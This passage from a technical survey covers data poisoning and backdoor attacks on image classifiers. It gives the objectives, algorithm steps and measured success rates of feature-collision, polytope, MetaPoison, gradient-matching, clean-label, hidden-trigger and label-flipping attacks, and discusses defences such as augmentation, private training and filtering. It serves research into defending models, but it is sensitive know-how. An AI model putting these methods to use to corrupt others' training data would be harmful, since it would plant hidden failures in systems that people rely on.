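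Zhu and colleagues' solution, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of matching it. The poisons' features are the corners of a shape, called a convex polytope, that contains every weighted average of them. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of features is the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose two poisons score +0.2 and +1.0 for "ship", where a positive score means the classifier chooses that class. A target halfway between them must score +0.6, so the classifier also classifies it as a ship. They also proved that if the target is outside the shape, some linear classifier puts all the poisons in their labeled class but not the target.

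With $k$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and $m$ surrogate extractors $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x,\, c} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(x_j) \bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t) \rVert^2}, \qquad c_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij} = 1$$

while keeping every pixel of each poison within a fixed distance of its base image. The weights $c_{ij}$ can be different for each surrogate, so the target may be anywhere inside the shape. The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and changing the poisons slightly to reduce the remaining distance.

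Zhu and colleagues made five poisoned ship images to get a chosen frog image classified as a ship. The poisons made up 1% of the 500 images used to train the victim network's new last layer. To make them, the attackers used 18 surrogate networks of six designs, randomly switching off some of the surrogates' neurons to imitate a wider variety of networks. They tested eight victims, including two with designs not found among the surrogates. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of them.

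When the victim retrained the whole network, Convex Polytope almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target in the features of several layers. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time against networks with the same design as one of the surrogates, but still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates' designs.

### Putting the target in the centre

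Nothing in Convex Polytope moves the target further in once it is just inside the shape. The shape is slightly different in the victim's features, so a target near the edge may end up outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by setting every weight to $1/k$, so the attacker matches the average of the poisons' features to the target. This puts the target at the centre and removes the search for weights, which took most of the time. Making five poisons with 18 surrogates took 47 minutes instead of about 17 hours.

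A version that also averages over several random draws of switched-off neurons succeeded 7.44 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope against victims who trained only the last layer, and 26.75 points more often against victims who retrained the whole network. To check that centring was the cause, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were closer to equal.

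The attack still needs a visible change to work well. Both polytope papers allowed each pixel value to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255, and Aghakhani and colleagues admit that the noise is noticeable. In a shorter run with five poisons, they measured the success of Bullseye Polytope at different limits:

| Largest change per pixel value | In steps out of 255 | Attacks that succeeded |
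|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.6 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 12.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.5% |

A limit of about 2 steps had been enough for perfect success when the attacker knew the extractor.

An attacker can also target an object rather than a single photograph of it. Aghakhani and colleagues matched the poisons to the average features of five pictures of a car from different angles. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the model misclassified about half of the views of the car that the attacker hadn't used, over 16 percentage points more than when they matched the same number of poisons to one picture.

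The filter that compares labels with neighbours also works against Bullseye Polytope if it checks enough neighbours. Checking ten neighbours reduced the attack's success from 42.5% to zero with five poisons, but only from 57.75% to 26.5% with ten poisons. The filter can fail if the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class, because the poisons' label can then be the most common one among the neighbours.

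These success rates rest on a generous assumption. The attacker's surrogates had learned from the same images as the victim's extractor. When the two had no training images in common, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the attacks under stricter conditions, with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, changes of at most 8 steps out of 255, and only one surrogate:

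| Attack | Attacker knows the extractor | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |

When the attacker didn't know the victim's feature extractor, arranging the poisons better in feature space made almost no difference. Using more surrogate networks and more poisons helped much more. With 250 poisons made using several network designs, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time against such extractors, and Convex Polytope succeeded 37% of the time. But the training set had only 250 images per class, and all the poisons for a target come from one class, so the attacker would have to supply every image in that class.

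## Correctly labelled poison against networks trained from scratch

Feature collision depends on a feature extractor that is already trained and will hardly change. The attacker gives a picture of a frog the features of an aeroplane, and the victim's last layer learns to label those features "frog". A network trained from scratch starts from random values, so it has no useful features for the attacker to imitate. It learns its features from the labelled images, including the poisons. Each poison is still mostly a picture of a frog labelled "frog", so training gives it a frog's features. The aeroplane keeps its own features, so the poisons don't cause the network to classify it as a frog.

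Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *MetaPoison*. They used feature collision to alter pictures of dogs to try to make a network trained on them classify a chosen bird as a dog, but the attack failed at every poison budget. They considered training from scratch the more important case because the large datasets it uses often come from the web, where an attacker can more easily add something. Datasets for retraining an existing network tend to be small and well curated.

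### Looking two updates ahead

MetaPoison returns to the bilevel problem that feature collision had avoided. Back-gradient optimisation, the 2017 attack, simulated 60 to 200 training updates to find out what a poison would do. MetaPoison simulates two:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X, \theta_1), \qquad X \leftarrow X - \beta\, \nabla_X L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

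Here $X$ is the set of poisoned images, $\theta_0$ the current parameters of a surrogate network and $\eta$ the size of a training update. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ also covers the clean images, which the formula omits. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants, and $\beta$ controls how far the images change. The first two equations are ordinary training updates on the poisoned data. The third changes the poison in the direction that would have made those two updates more useful to the attacker.

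Poison tuned to a single surrogate fails on other networks, because the attacker can't predict the victim's random starting values or the order in which it will see the images. The poison also has to work at every stage of training. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages:

1. The attacker trains the surrogates on clean data and stops each one after a different number of passes over the data, so that some are nearly untrained and others are well advanced.
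2. The attacker copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two updates on data that includes the poison, and measures $L_{\text{adv}}$.
3. The attacker averages the 24 results and changes the pixels slightly to reduce the average.
4. Each surrogate trains for one more pass. Any that reaches the end of its schedule starts again from new random values.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 sixty times.

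Huang and colleagues argue that a longer simulation would not help, because the first few updates approximate the poison's effect well and many more would fit the poison too closely to one training run. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, plus a slight shift in colour. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

They then trained six networks from scratch for each of ten target birds. With 1% of the training set (500 images) poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. Most of the decline in success rate came as the poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog image occasionally worked. Poisoning less than 10% of the training set hardly changed overall accuracy.

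MetaPoison also worked better than feature collision when the victim retrained an existing network instead of training one from scratch. With 25 poisons among 50,000 images, it succeeded every time, without laying a faint copy of the target over the poisons. Retraining moved the target's features across the decision boundary, even though the poisons' features did not match them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack may therefore weaken filters that look for images whose features lie among those of another class.

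MetaPoison also allows a wider choice of goals than feature collision, which can only give the target the poisons' label. An attacker can alter images from the target's own class so that the network no longer recognises the target, much as a person might submit altered photos of themselves to a face recognition system to avoid being identified later. Poisoning 10% of the training set this way made networks misclassify a chosen bird 100% of the time and a chosen aeroplane 95% of the time.

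Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained classifiers on customers' images but kept its network design and settings hidden. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had altered using their own surrogate networks, and trained 20 models, two for each target bird. With 0.5% poison, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, though 20 models give only a rough estimate.

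### Matching the gradient

MetaPoison was too slow for larger datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one GPU. Its own attack took less than four hours because it doesn't simulate training.

Witches' Brew alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, which determines how training changes the network's parameters, points in the same direction as the gradient the target would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label. If the target is a picture of an otter and the attacker wants the network to call it a Labrador, the poisons are pictures of Labradors, and learning them also teaches the network to call the otter a Labrador.

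Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the target $t$ would produce with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and let $g_p$ be the sum of the gradients of the $P$ poisons:

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(t, \theta),\, y_{\text{adv}}), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(p_i, \theta),\, y_i)$$

$F$ is the network, and $p_i = x_i + \delta_i$ is a poison, made by adding a change $\delta_i$ to an original image $x_i$. Its correct label is $y_i$. The attacker minimises

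$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has two parameters, with $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$. The cosine is 24/25 and $B$ is 0.04. A training update that moves the parameters by $-0.01\, g_p$ reduces the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.24, even though the target is not in the training set. If $g_p$ were $(-4, 3)$, the gradients would be at right angles and the update would leave that loss almost unchanged.

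The objective ignores gradient lengths because they vary so much during training that no poison could match them throughout. In a test on CIFAR-10, also matching the lengths reduced the success rate from 91% to 61%, although matching them worked better on very narrow networks.

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed.
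2. The attacker picks $P$ training images from the class that the target should end up in, and adds small random changes to them.
3. The attacker randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips the poisons, as the victim will probably do during training, and calculates $B$.
4. The attacker adjusts the pixels to reduce $B$, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, usually 8 or 16 steps out of 255.
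5. After 250 rounds of steps 3 and 4, the attacker starts again with new random changes. Out of eight attempts, the attacker keeps the poisons with the lowest $B$.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle stays safely below 90 degrees in the later part of training, and the updates are small enough, each update lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The attacker enforces the angle condition at only one set of parameters, but the victim passes through many others, so the researchers measured the angle while a victim trained. The average cosine of the angle stayed above zero throughout when the data contained poison, but it became negative on clean data, so training without poison was moving the network away from the wrong answer.

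On CIFAR-10, they used ten random targets and trained eight new networks for each. With 1% poison and a limit of 16 steps, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, Bullseye Polytope's objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. The older objectives did better against a small six-layer network when the limit was 32 steps, where feature collision reached 52.5%, so it does not always fail against networks trained from scratch. A larger budget hardly helped gradient matching with a single target:

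| Number of targets | Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Success per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 6% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 65% |
| 16 | 4% | 18% |

On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 0.05% of the training images and a limit of 8 steps compromised a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. Geiping and colleagues usually allowed 0.1%. All the poisons come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an average class holds 0.1% of the images, so the smaller budget meant altering about half of that class and the larger one meant altering roughly all of it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 1% budget is a tenth of one class.

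The attacker doesn't need the victim to use every poison. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's ImageNet data, including half of the poisons, all five attacks still succeeded. With 70% removed, three of the five did. Against Cloud AutoML, they needed a pixel-change limit of 32 steps and tried only one target. In five training runs, the attacker's label was always among the model's top five answers but came first only once.

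### The same attacks under common conditions

Published success rates were hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, classes and pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the older attacks, changing one condition at a time, and found that ordinary training practices also made them much less successful. Against networks trained with the Adam optimiser, feature collision had succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. When the researchers switched to stochastic gradient descent, then the usual choice for image networks, and added random crops and flips, feature collision fell to 51%. Convex Polytope fell to 12% according to their detailed results, although their main text gives 19%.

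The earlier transfer-learning tests had also used some of the same images for the original training and the retraining. With separate datasets, feature collision's success fell to 16%, but Convex Polytope's rose to 100%. Success also depended on the size of the dataset, even with the poison held at 1%, so the percentage of poison alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. When the dataset grew from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 with 500, Convex Polytope's success fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

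For training from scratch, the benchmark let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. On CIFAR-10, the attacker made 500 poisons with a ResNet-18, and the researchers averaged the results over three victim designs. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the attacker had 250 poisons and knew the victim's design.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
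| Convex Polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that worked on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded far less often than the 90% reported in its own paper. The stricter pixel limit accounts for part of the drop, since it succeeded only 45% of the time even when the victim was a ResNet-18. Unfamiliar designs account for the rest, with success falling to 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves with two surrogates of each design, success against VGG11 rose to 35%, but the attacker then has to guess which designs to include. Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. It comes from only 25 trials but is too high to be a fluke, so an attack on features can sometimes work against a network trained from scratch.

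Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked how much poison one website could supply. They searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each site. No site supplied more than 14 images of any class. An attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the smaller budget above.

Success also depends on the target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports that the success of gradient matching varied widely across 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, so an average over ten targets can easily mislead.

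### Altering the whole training set

Attackers who controlled a few per cent of the training data had been able to do little to a neural network's overall accuracy. Someone who can alter all of the data can do far more damage without changing any labels. The usual motive is protective, since people who post photographs, or a company that hosts them, may want to stop others from training on the images.

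Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples* (a different Huang from MetaPoison's), made images that are too easy to learn from. They search for noise that lowers the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i)$$

The algorithm trains a network for a few updates, adjusts the noise $\delta_i$ to reduce the network's errors, and repeats until almost none remain. The limit $\epsilon$ is again 8 steps out of 255. A new network trained on the result quickly reaches a low loss by using the noise, which leaves little training signal for learning what the pictures show. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 20%.

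Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They took a network already trained on clean data, with parameters $\theta^\star$, and looked for noise that raises its loss:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i + \delta_i, \theta^\star),\, y_i)$$

Fowl and colleagues altered images with a standard evasion attack, kept their correct labels and put them into a training set. A ResNet-18 trained on them classified 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, worse than the 10% it would get by guessing. A variant that pushes every image of one class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 67% to 1.5%. Huang and colleagues had already tried noise that raises the loss, and found that it did not stop learning when each image had different noise. They used 20 optimisation steps, compared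 with 250 for Fowl and colleagues, which may account for some of the difference.

Fowl and colleagues attribute the damage to the features that the noise adds. If the noise gives a dog picture features that networks associate with cats, a network trained on it with the label "dog" learns to classify cats as dogs, and they found this pattern of mistakes. When they relabelled each altered image with the class that the original network predicted for it, accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. The noise therefore affects training much like flipped labels do, even though the labels look correct to a person.

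Both methods lose most of their effect if the victim also has clean images. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on everything reached 87% accuracy, slightly better than the 84% reached by one trained on the clean fifth alone. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result with 90% altered. The altered images add little to training, but they don't spoil what the network learns from the others. The methods can still protect a person whose photographs are all altered. In a face recognition test with more than 10,000 people, the system recognised 16% of clean photographs of 50 protected people, compared with 86% for everybody else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the figure for protected people to 8%. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites later work that applies the idea to music, medical scans, graphs and text.

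Adversarial training weakens both methods. At each update, the developer first changes the training images, within a small limit, to make the network err as much as possible, and then trains it to classify the changed images correctly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i)$$

Adversarial training keeps changing the images in ways that disrupt any faint fixed pattern, so the network can't rely on one. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy to 79% against unlearnable examples and 83% against adversarial poison. But it requires much more computation and reduces accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76% to 48% for one network on ImageNet. Other defences worked much less well against the adversarial poison. Adding noise to the gradients restored accuracy to only 25%, and blending the training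 images restored it to 16%.

### Defences against targeted poison

Developers routinely crop and flip training images at random, a form of data augmentation that can disrupt the poison's finely tuned pixels. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, it reduced gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. But when the attacker made the same random changes while preparing the poison, the rate recovered to 91%.

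Mixup and CutMix are stronger forms of augmentation. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) report in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that both greatly reduce the threat from targeted poisoning, even when the attacker adapts to them, without making the network less accurate.

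Another defence limits how much any one image can affect the network. Differentially private training, developed to protect privacy, caps the length of each gradient and adds random noise. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* explains that this can work because poisons tend to produce longer gradients than clean examples do, and gradients that point in different directions. In its experiments, the defence stopped targeted attacks that used a single poison but only made attacks that used many poisons harder. Geiping and colleagues found that reducing the success of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 to below 15% lowered the network's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could also recover some of the lost success by adding the same level of noise while making the poisons.

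Filters that remove suspicious images had worked almost perfectly against feature collision, but gradient matching doesn't need the poison to have unusual features. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, then used a filter to delete the 500 images with the most unusual features. The filter caught 248 poisoned images, compared with the 200 that random deletion would have caught on average.

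*SAGE*, a defence published in 2026, starts from a few images that an expert has already checked. In its main tests on CIFAR-10 there are 22 of them, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on a separate dataset compares every other training image $x$ with these 22 and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j(x)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j(x)}}$$

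Here $s_j(x)$ is the similarity between $x$ and checked image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes $x$ if the score is at least 0.5. With $\tau = 13$, for example, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to every clean image scores 0.83, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.6 instead, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

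Without a defence, gradient matching with 500 poisons succeeded in 75% of 20 trials at a limit of 8 steps, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. The 2021 benchmark found only 45% for the same design at 8 steps, so relying on that figure could understate the risk. With SAGE, success was at most 5% at every limit. At 8 steps, SAGE removed an average of 482 of the 500 poisons, along with about 360 clean images. Another defence, EPIC, kept success to 5–10% but deleted about 40% of the training set.

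The 2019 filter by Peri and colleagues removed 205 images, including only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success fell from 75% to 10% and the network's accuracy from 95% to 90%. Deleting 0.4% of the data shouldn't lower accuracy by five points. Some other difference in how the networks were trained may have lowered both figures. If so, that difference also partly explains SAGE's success rates. The count of poisons found doesn't depend on how the victim trains, so it is better evidence that SAGE works.

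SAGE needs two confirmed poisons to start, and these are hard to find by eye. In an experiment cited in the SAGE paper, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered features and unchanged labels. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When these were picked at random instead, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. An attacker could try to evade SAGE by making the poisons less similar to one another, which would weaken them somewhat, but the paper does not test this.

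## Backdoor triggers with correct labels, or with only the labels changed

Gradient matching gets weaker as the attacker adds targets. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can put its trigger, such as a small coloured square, on any image before the trained model classifies it.

### Stamped images with wrong labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. The attacker copies some training images, pastes the trigger on the copies, labels them as a class of their choice (the target class), and adds them to the training set. Nothing else in the copies fits that label, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

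In tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of pairing a digit with a wrong answer. Each time, the network gave the wrong answer for at least 99.9% of the digits with the pixel, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then trained a road-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger. It classified 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

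The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that trains the network for a customer, so it controls the training settings as well as the data. The customer tests the network on images without the trigger and finds nothing wrong. The attacker has little reason to hide the wrong labels, because the customer receives only the network. Other researchers soon adapted the attack to victims who train their own networks on poisoned data and can therefore look at that data.

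Stamping and relabelling works with very few poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 images out of 50,000 were enough. The attack also works on much simpler models. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, pasted a white square on 5–20% of 8,000 small images and trained three standard classifiers. The attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time and never reduced clean accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduced one classifier's accuracy by 7 points, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

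The wrong labels make these poisons easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images. They then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Anyone looking through those 300 would see pictures of other things labelled "bird", all with the same black-and-white pattern in the corner.

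### Making the picture harder than the trigger

Turner and colleagues found that a backdoor attack hardly works when the attacker avoids wrong labels by stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. Even when they stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a stamped bird by its wings and beak, so it doesn't have to learn the trigger to classify the picture correctly.

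They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them, in one of two ways:

- They blended the bird with another class using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They searched for a list $z_1$ that reproduces the bird and a list $z_2$ that reproduces, say, a dog, and generated a new picture from $0.8\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2$. It still looks like a bird.
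- They added adversarial noise, which raises the loss of a separate, already trained network as far as possible within a fixed limit. The limit they chose comes to about 5 steps out of 255 per pixel value if the noise is spread evenly.

With the noise, 75 stamped images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. The trained network had a low loss on the poisoned images but a high loss on the same images without the trigger, which confirms that it relied on the trigger to classify them. In a test where every image of a class was poisoned, the network misclassified that whole class whenever the trigger was missing.

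The GAN method was less effective, perhaps because its pictures are blurry. When a picture shows little besides the trigger, a network can learn a weak link between the trigger and "bird", but that link won't override the features of a sharp dog picture at test time. Adversarial noise adds features of other classes, so the network has to learn to rely on the trigger despite them. A little random noise on the poisons made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker, which fits this explanation.

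These first tests used a fully visible pattern in one corner. Random cropping and flipping during training made that pattern almost useless, so Turner and colleagues put it in all four corners. They also made it fainter, changing pixel values by only 16 steps out of 255. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern on the finished network. Doing so raised the success rate to nearly 100% for every class where the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time.

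The attacker usually needs a trained model to prepare a clean-label backdoor. *Checkerboard* (2026) compares ten earlier clean-label backdoors and lists only one that involves no training by the attacker. Its own trigger comes from a formula and requires neither training nor data.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training images

An attacker can also teach a network to respond to a trigger that never appears in the training data. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, did this with feature collision. *Poison Frogs* had given a frog picture the features of one particular aeroplane. Saha and colleagues give a picture $t$ from the target class the features of a picture $\tilde{s}$ from another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on it:

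$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the poison, $f$ is the feature extractor, and the limit $\epsilon$ is 16 steps out of 255. A single pair would produce a backdoor for only one picture, with the trigger in one place, so the attacker makes 100 poisons together. In every round, they paste the trigger at random positions on a new random set of source pictures, pair each picture with the poison whose features are closest, and move each poison slightly towards its partner.

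In the main test, the victim trained the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The attacker added 100 poisoned images to the 800 clean images of the target class. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture, but accuracy on source-class pictures with the trigger fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. Stamping the trigger on 100 images and relabelling them reduced accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective. With 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time using 400 poisoned images and 63% using 1,000.

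Like other feature collisions, this attack depends on the feature extractor staying fixed. In another test, accuracy on triggered pictures was 50% when the victim trained only the last layer and 65% when the victim trained the last three. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found that the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time against networks trained from scratch.

Their own attack uses gradient matching instead. The poisons' gradient has to point in the same direction as the average gradient of $K$ source pictures $s_k$ that carry the trigger $p$ and the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$:

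$$g_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(s_k + p,\, \theta),\, y_{\text{adv}})$$

On CIFAR-10, this succeeded only 19% of the time with the trigger in a fixed corner and 34% with the trigger in random places. Souri and colleagues made two further changes. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, because they influence training most. The attacker also retrains the surrogate network four times on the unfinished poisons, because the victim will train on poisoned data too. Together, they raised the success rate to 85%, with 500 poisons and a limit of 16 steps.

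| Training set | Images poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% (50 images) | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% (100 images) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% (250 images) | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% (500 images) | 85% |
| ImageNet | 0.05% | 44% |

These figures are for an attacker who knows the design of the victim's network. With a single surrogate network of a different design, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30%. Using several surrogates raised it to between 42% and 70%. Results varied widely between pairs of classes. Of the defences Souri and colleagues tried, the two that reduced the success rate to about 15% or less also reduced the network's accuracy from 92% to 72% or lower.

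They also tested the label-consistent attack, which succeeded less than 5% of the time. But they had to fade its poisons to meet the 16-step limit, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones with a more visible pattern.

### Changing only the labels

Somebody who controls only the labels can't show the network a trigger or anything that imitates one. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, nevertheless planted backdoors for triggers chosen in advance. Their attack, FLIP, searches for labels that make training on clean pictures change the network in the same way as training on stamped ones:

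1. The attacker trains a network, the expert, on ordinary stamped and relabelled poison, and saves its parameters at many stages.
2. The attacker picks a saved stage $\theta_k$ and computes two separate training updates from it. One uses a batch that includes stamped images and gives $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same pictures without the trigger, with labels that the attacker can adjust, and gives $\phi_{k+1}$.
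3. The attacker adjusts the labels to bring the two results closer together. At this point the labels are soft, meaning that each one spreads its weight over several classes, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
4. After many repetitions at different stages, the attacker flips the labels for which a wrong class most outscores the right one, and leaves the rest as they were.

In step 3, the attacker minimises

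$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the stamped batch moves two parameters by (3, 4) and the clean batch moves them by (3, 3), the result is 1/25. If this result were zero at every update, the victim would end up with the expert's parameters, including the backdoor. Like gradient matching, this requires only one update at a time, and the attack takes under an hour on one GPU.

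Jha and colleagues tried to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 classify trucks with a trigger as deer. As triggers, they used a faint wave across the whole picture, small patches in the four corners, and three recoloured pixels. For comparison, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen trucks to "deer" and tested the network with the wave trigger.

| Labels flipped | FLIP, wave | FLIP, corner patches | FLIP, three pixels | Random trucks, wave |
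|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 flips and the wave trigger, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Random flipping reached 95% success only when the attacker relabelled all 5,000 trucks, which lowered clean accuracy to 83%. This is hardly a backdoor, because a network trained to label every truck a deer will do so with or without the trigger. Flipping the labels of the images that most resembled the wave pixel by pixel worked somewhat better than random flipping, but it succeeded only 32% of the time with 1,500 flips, so resemblance to the trigger explains little of FLIP's success.

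Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, use a generative network to find features that already occur in some of the training pictures and are easy to learn as a trigger. The attacker then needs to flip very few labels, and clean accuracy falls by less than 1%.

Paid annotators, for example, could carry out such an attack, since they label images that someone else has collected. But they would have to label much of the dataset. In Jha and colleagues' tests, an attacker with access to 40% of the images succeeded 63% of the time with 1,000 flips, and one with access to 20% succeeded only 16% of the time.

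The labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network on clean pictures labelled with the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers had considered this a defence against backdoors, because the student is never trained on the trigger. An ordinary backdoored teacher did not pass its backdoor on. The teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, and its student 0.2% of the time.

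FLIP's soft labels pass the backdoor to the student model if the attacker can return any label for each of the student's pictures. Even when every label gave at least 80% of its weight to the true class, the student classified 86% of trucks with the wave trigger as deer.

SPECTRE, a filter that looks for statistical outliers among the network's internal features, can detect FLIP's labels. It kept the attack's success below 4% in every test. Two older filters mostly failed against the wave and corner-patch triggers.

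### What a person checking the data could find

A person can inspect the pictures for signs of tampering, or compare each label with what its picture shows. The attacks differ in which of these checks could expose them:

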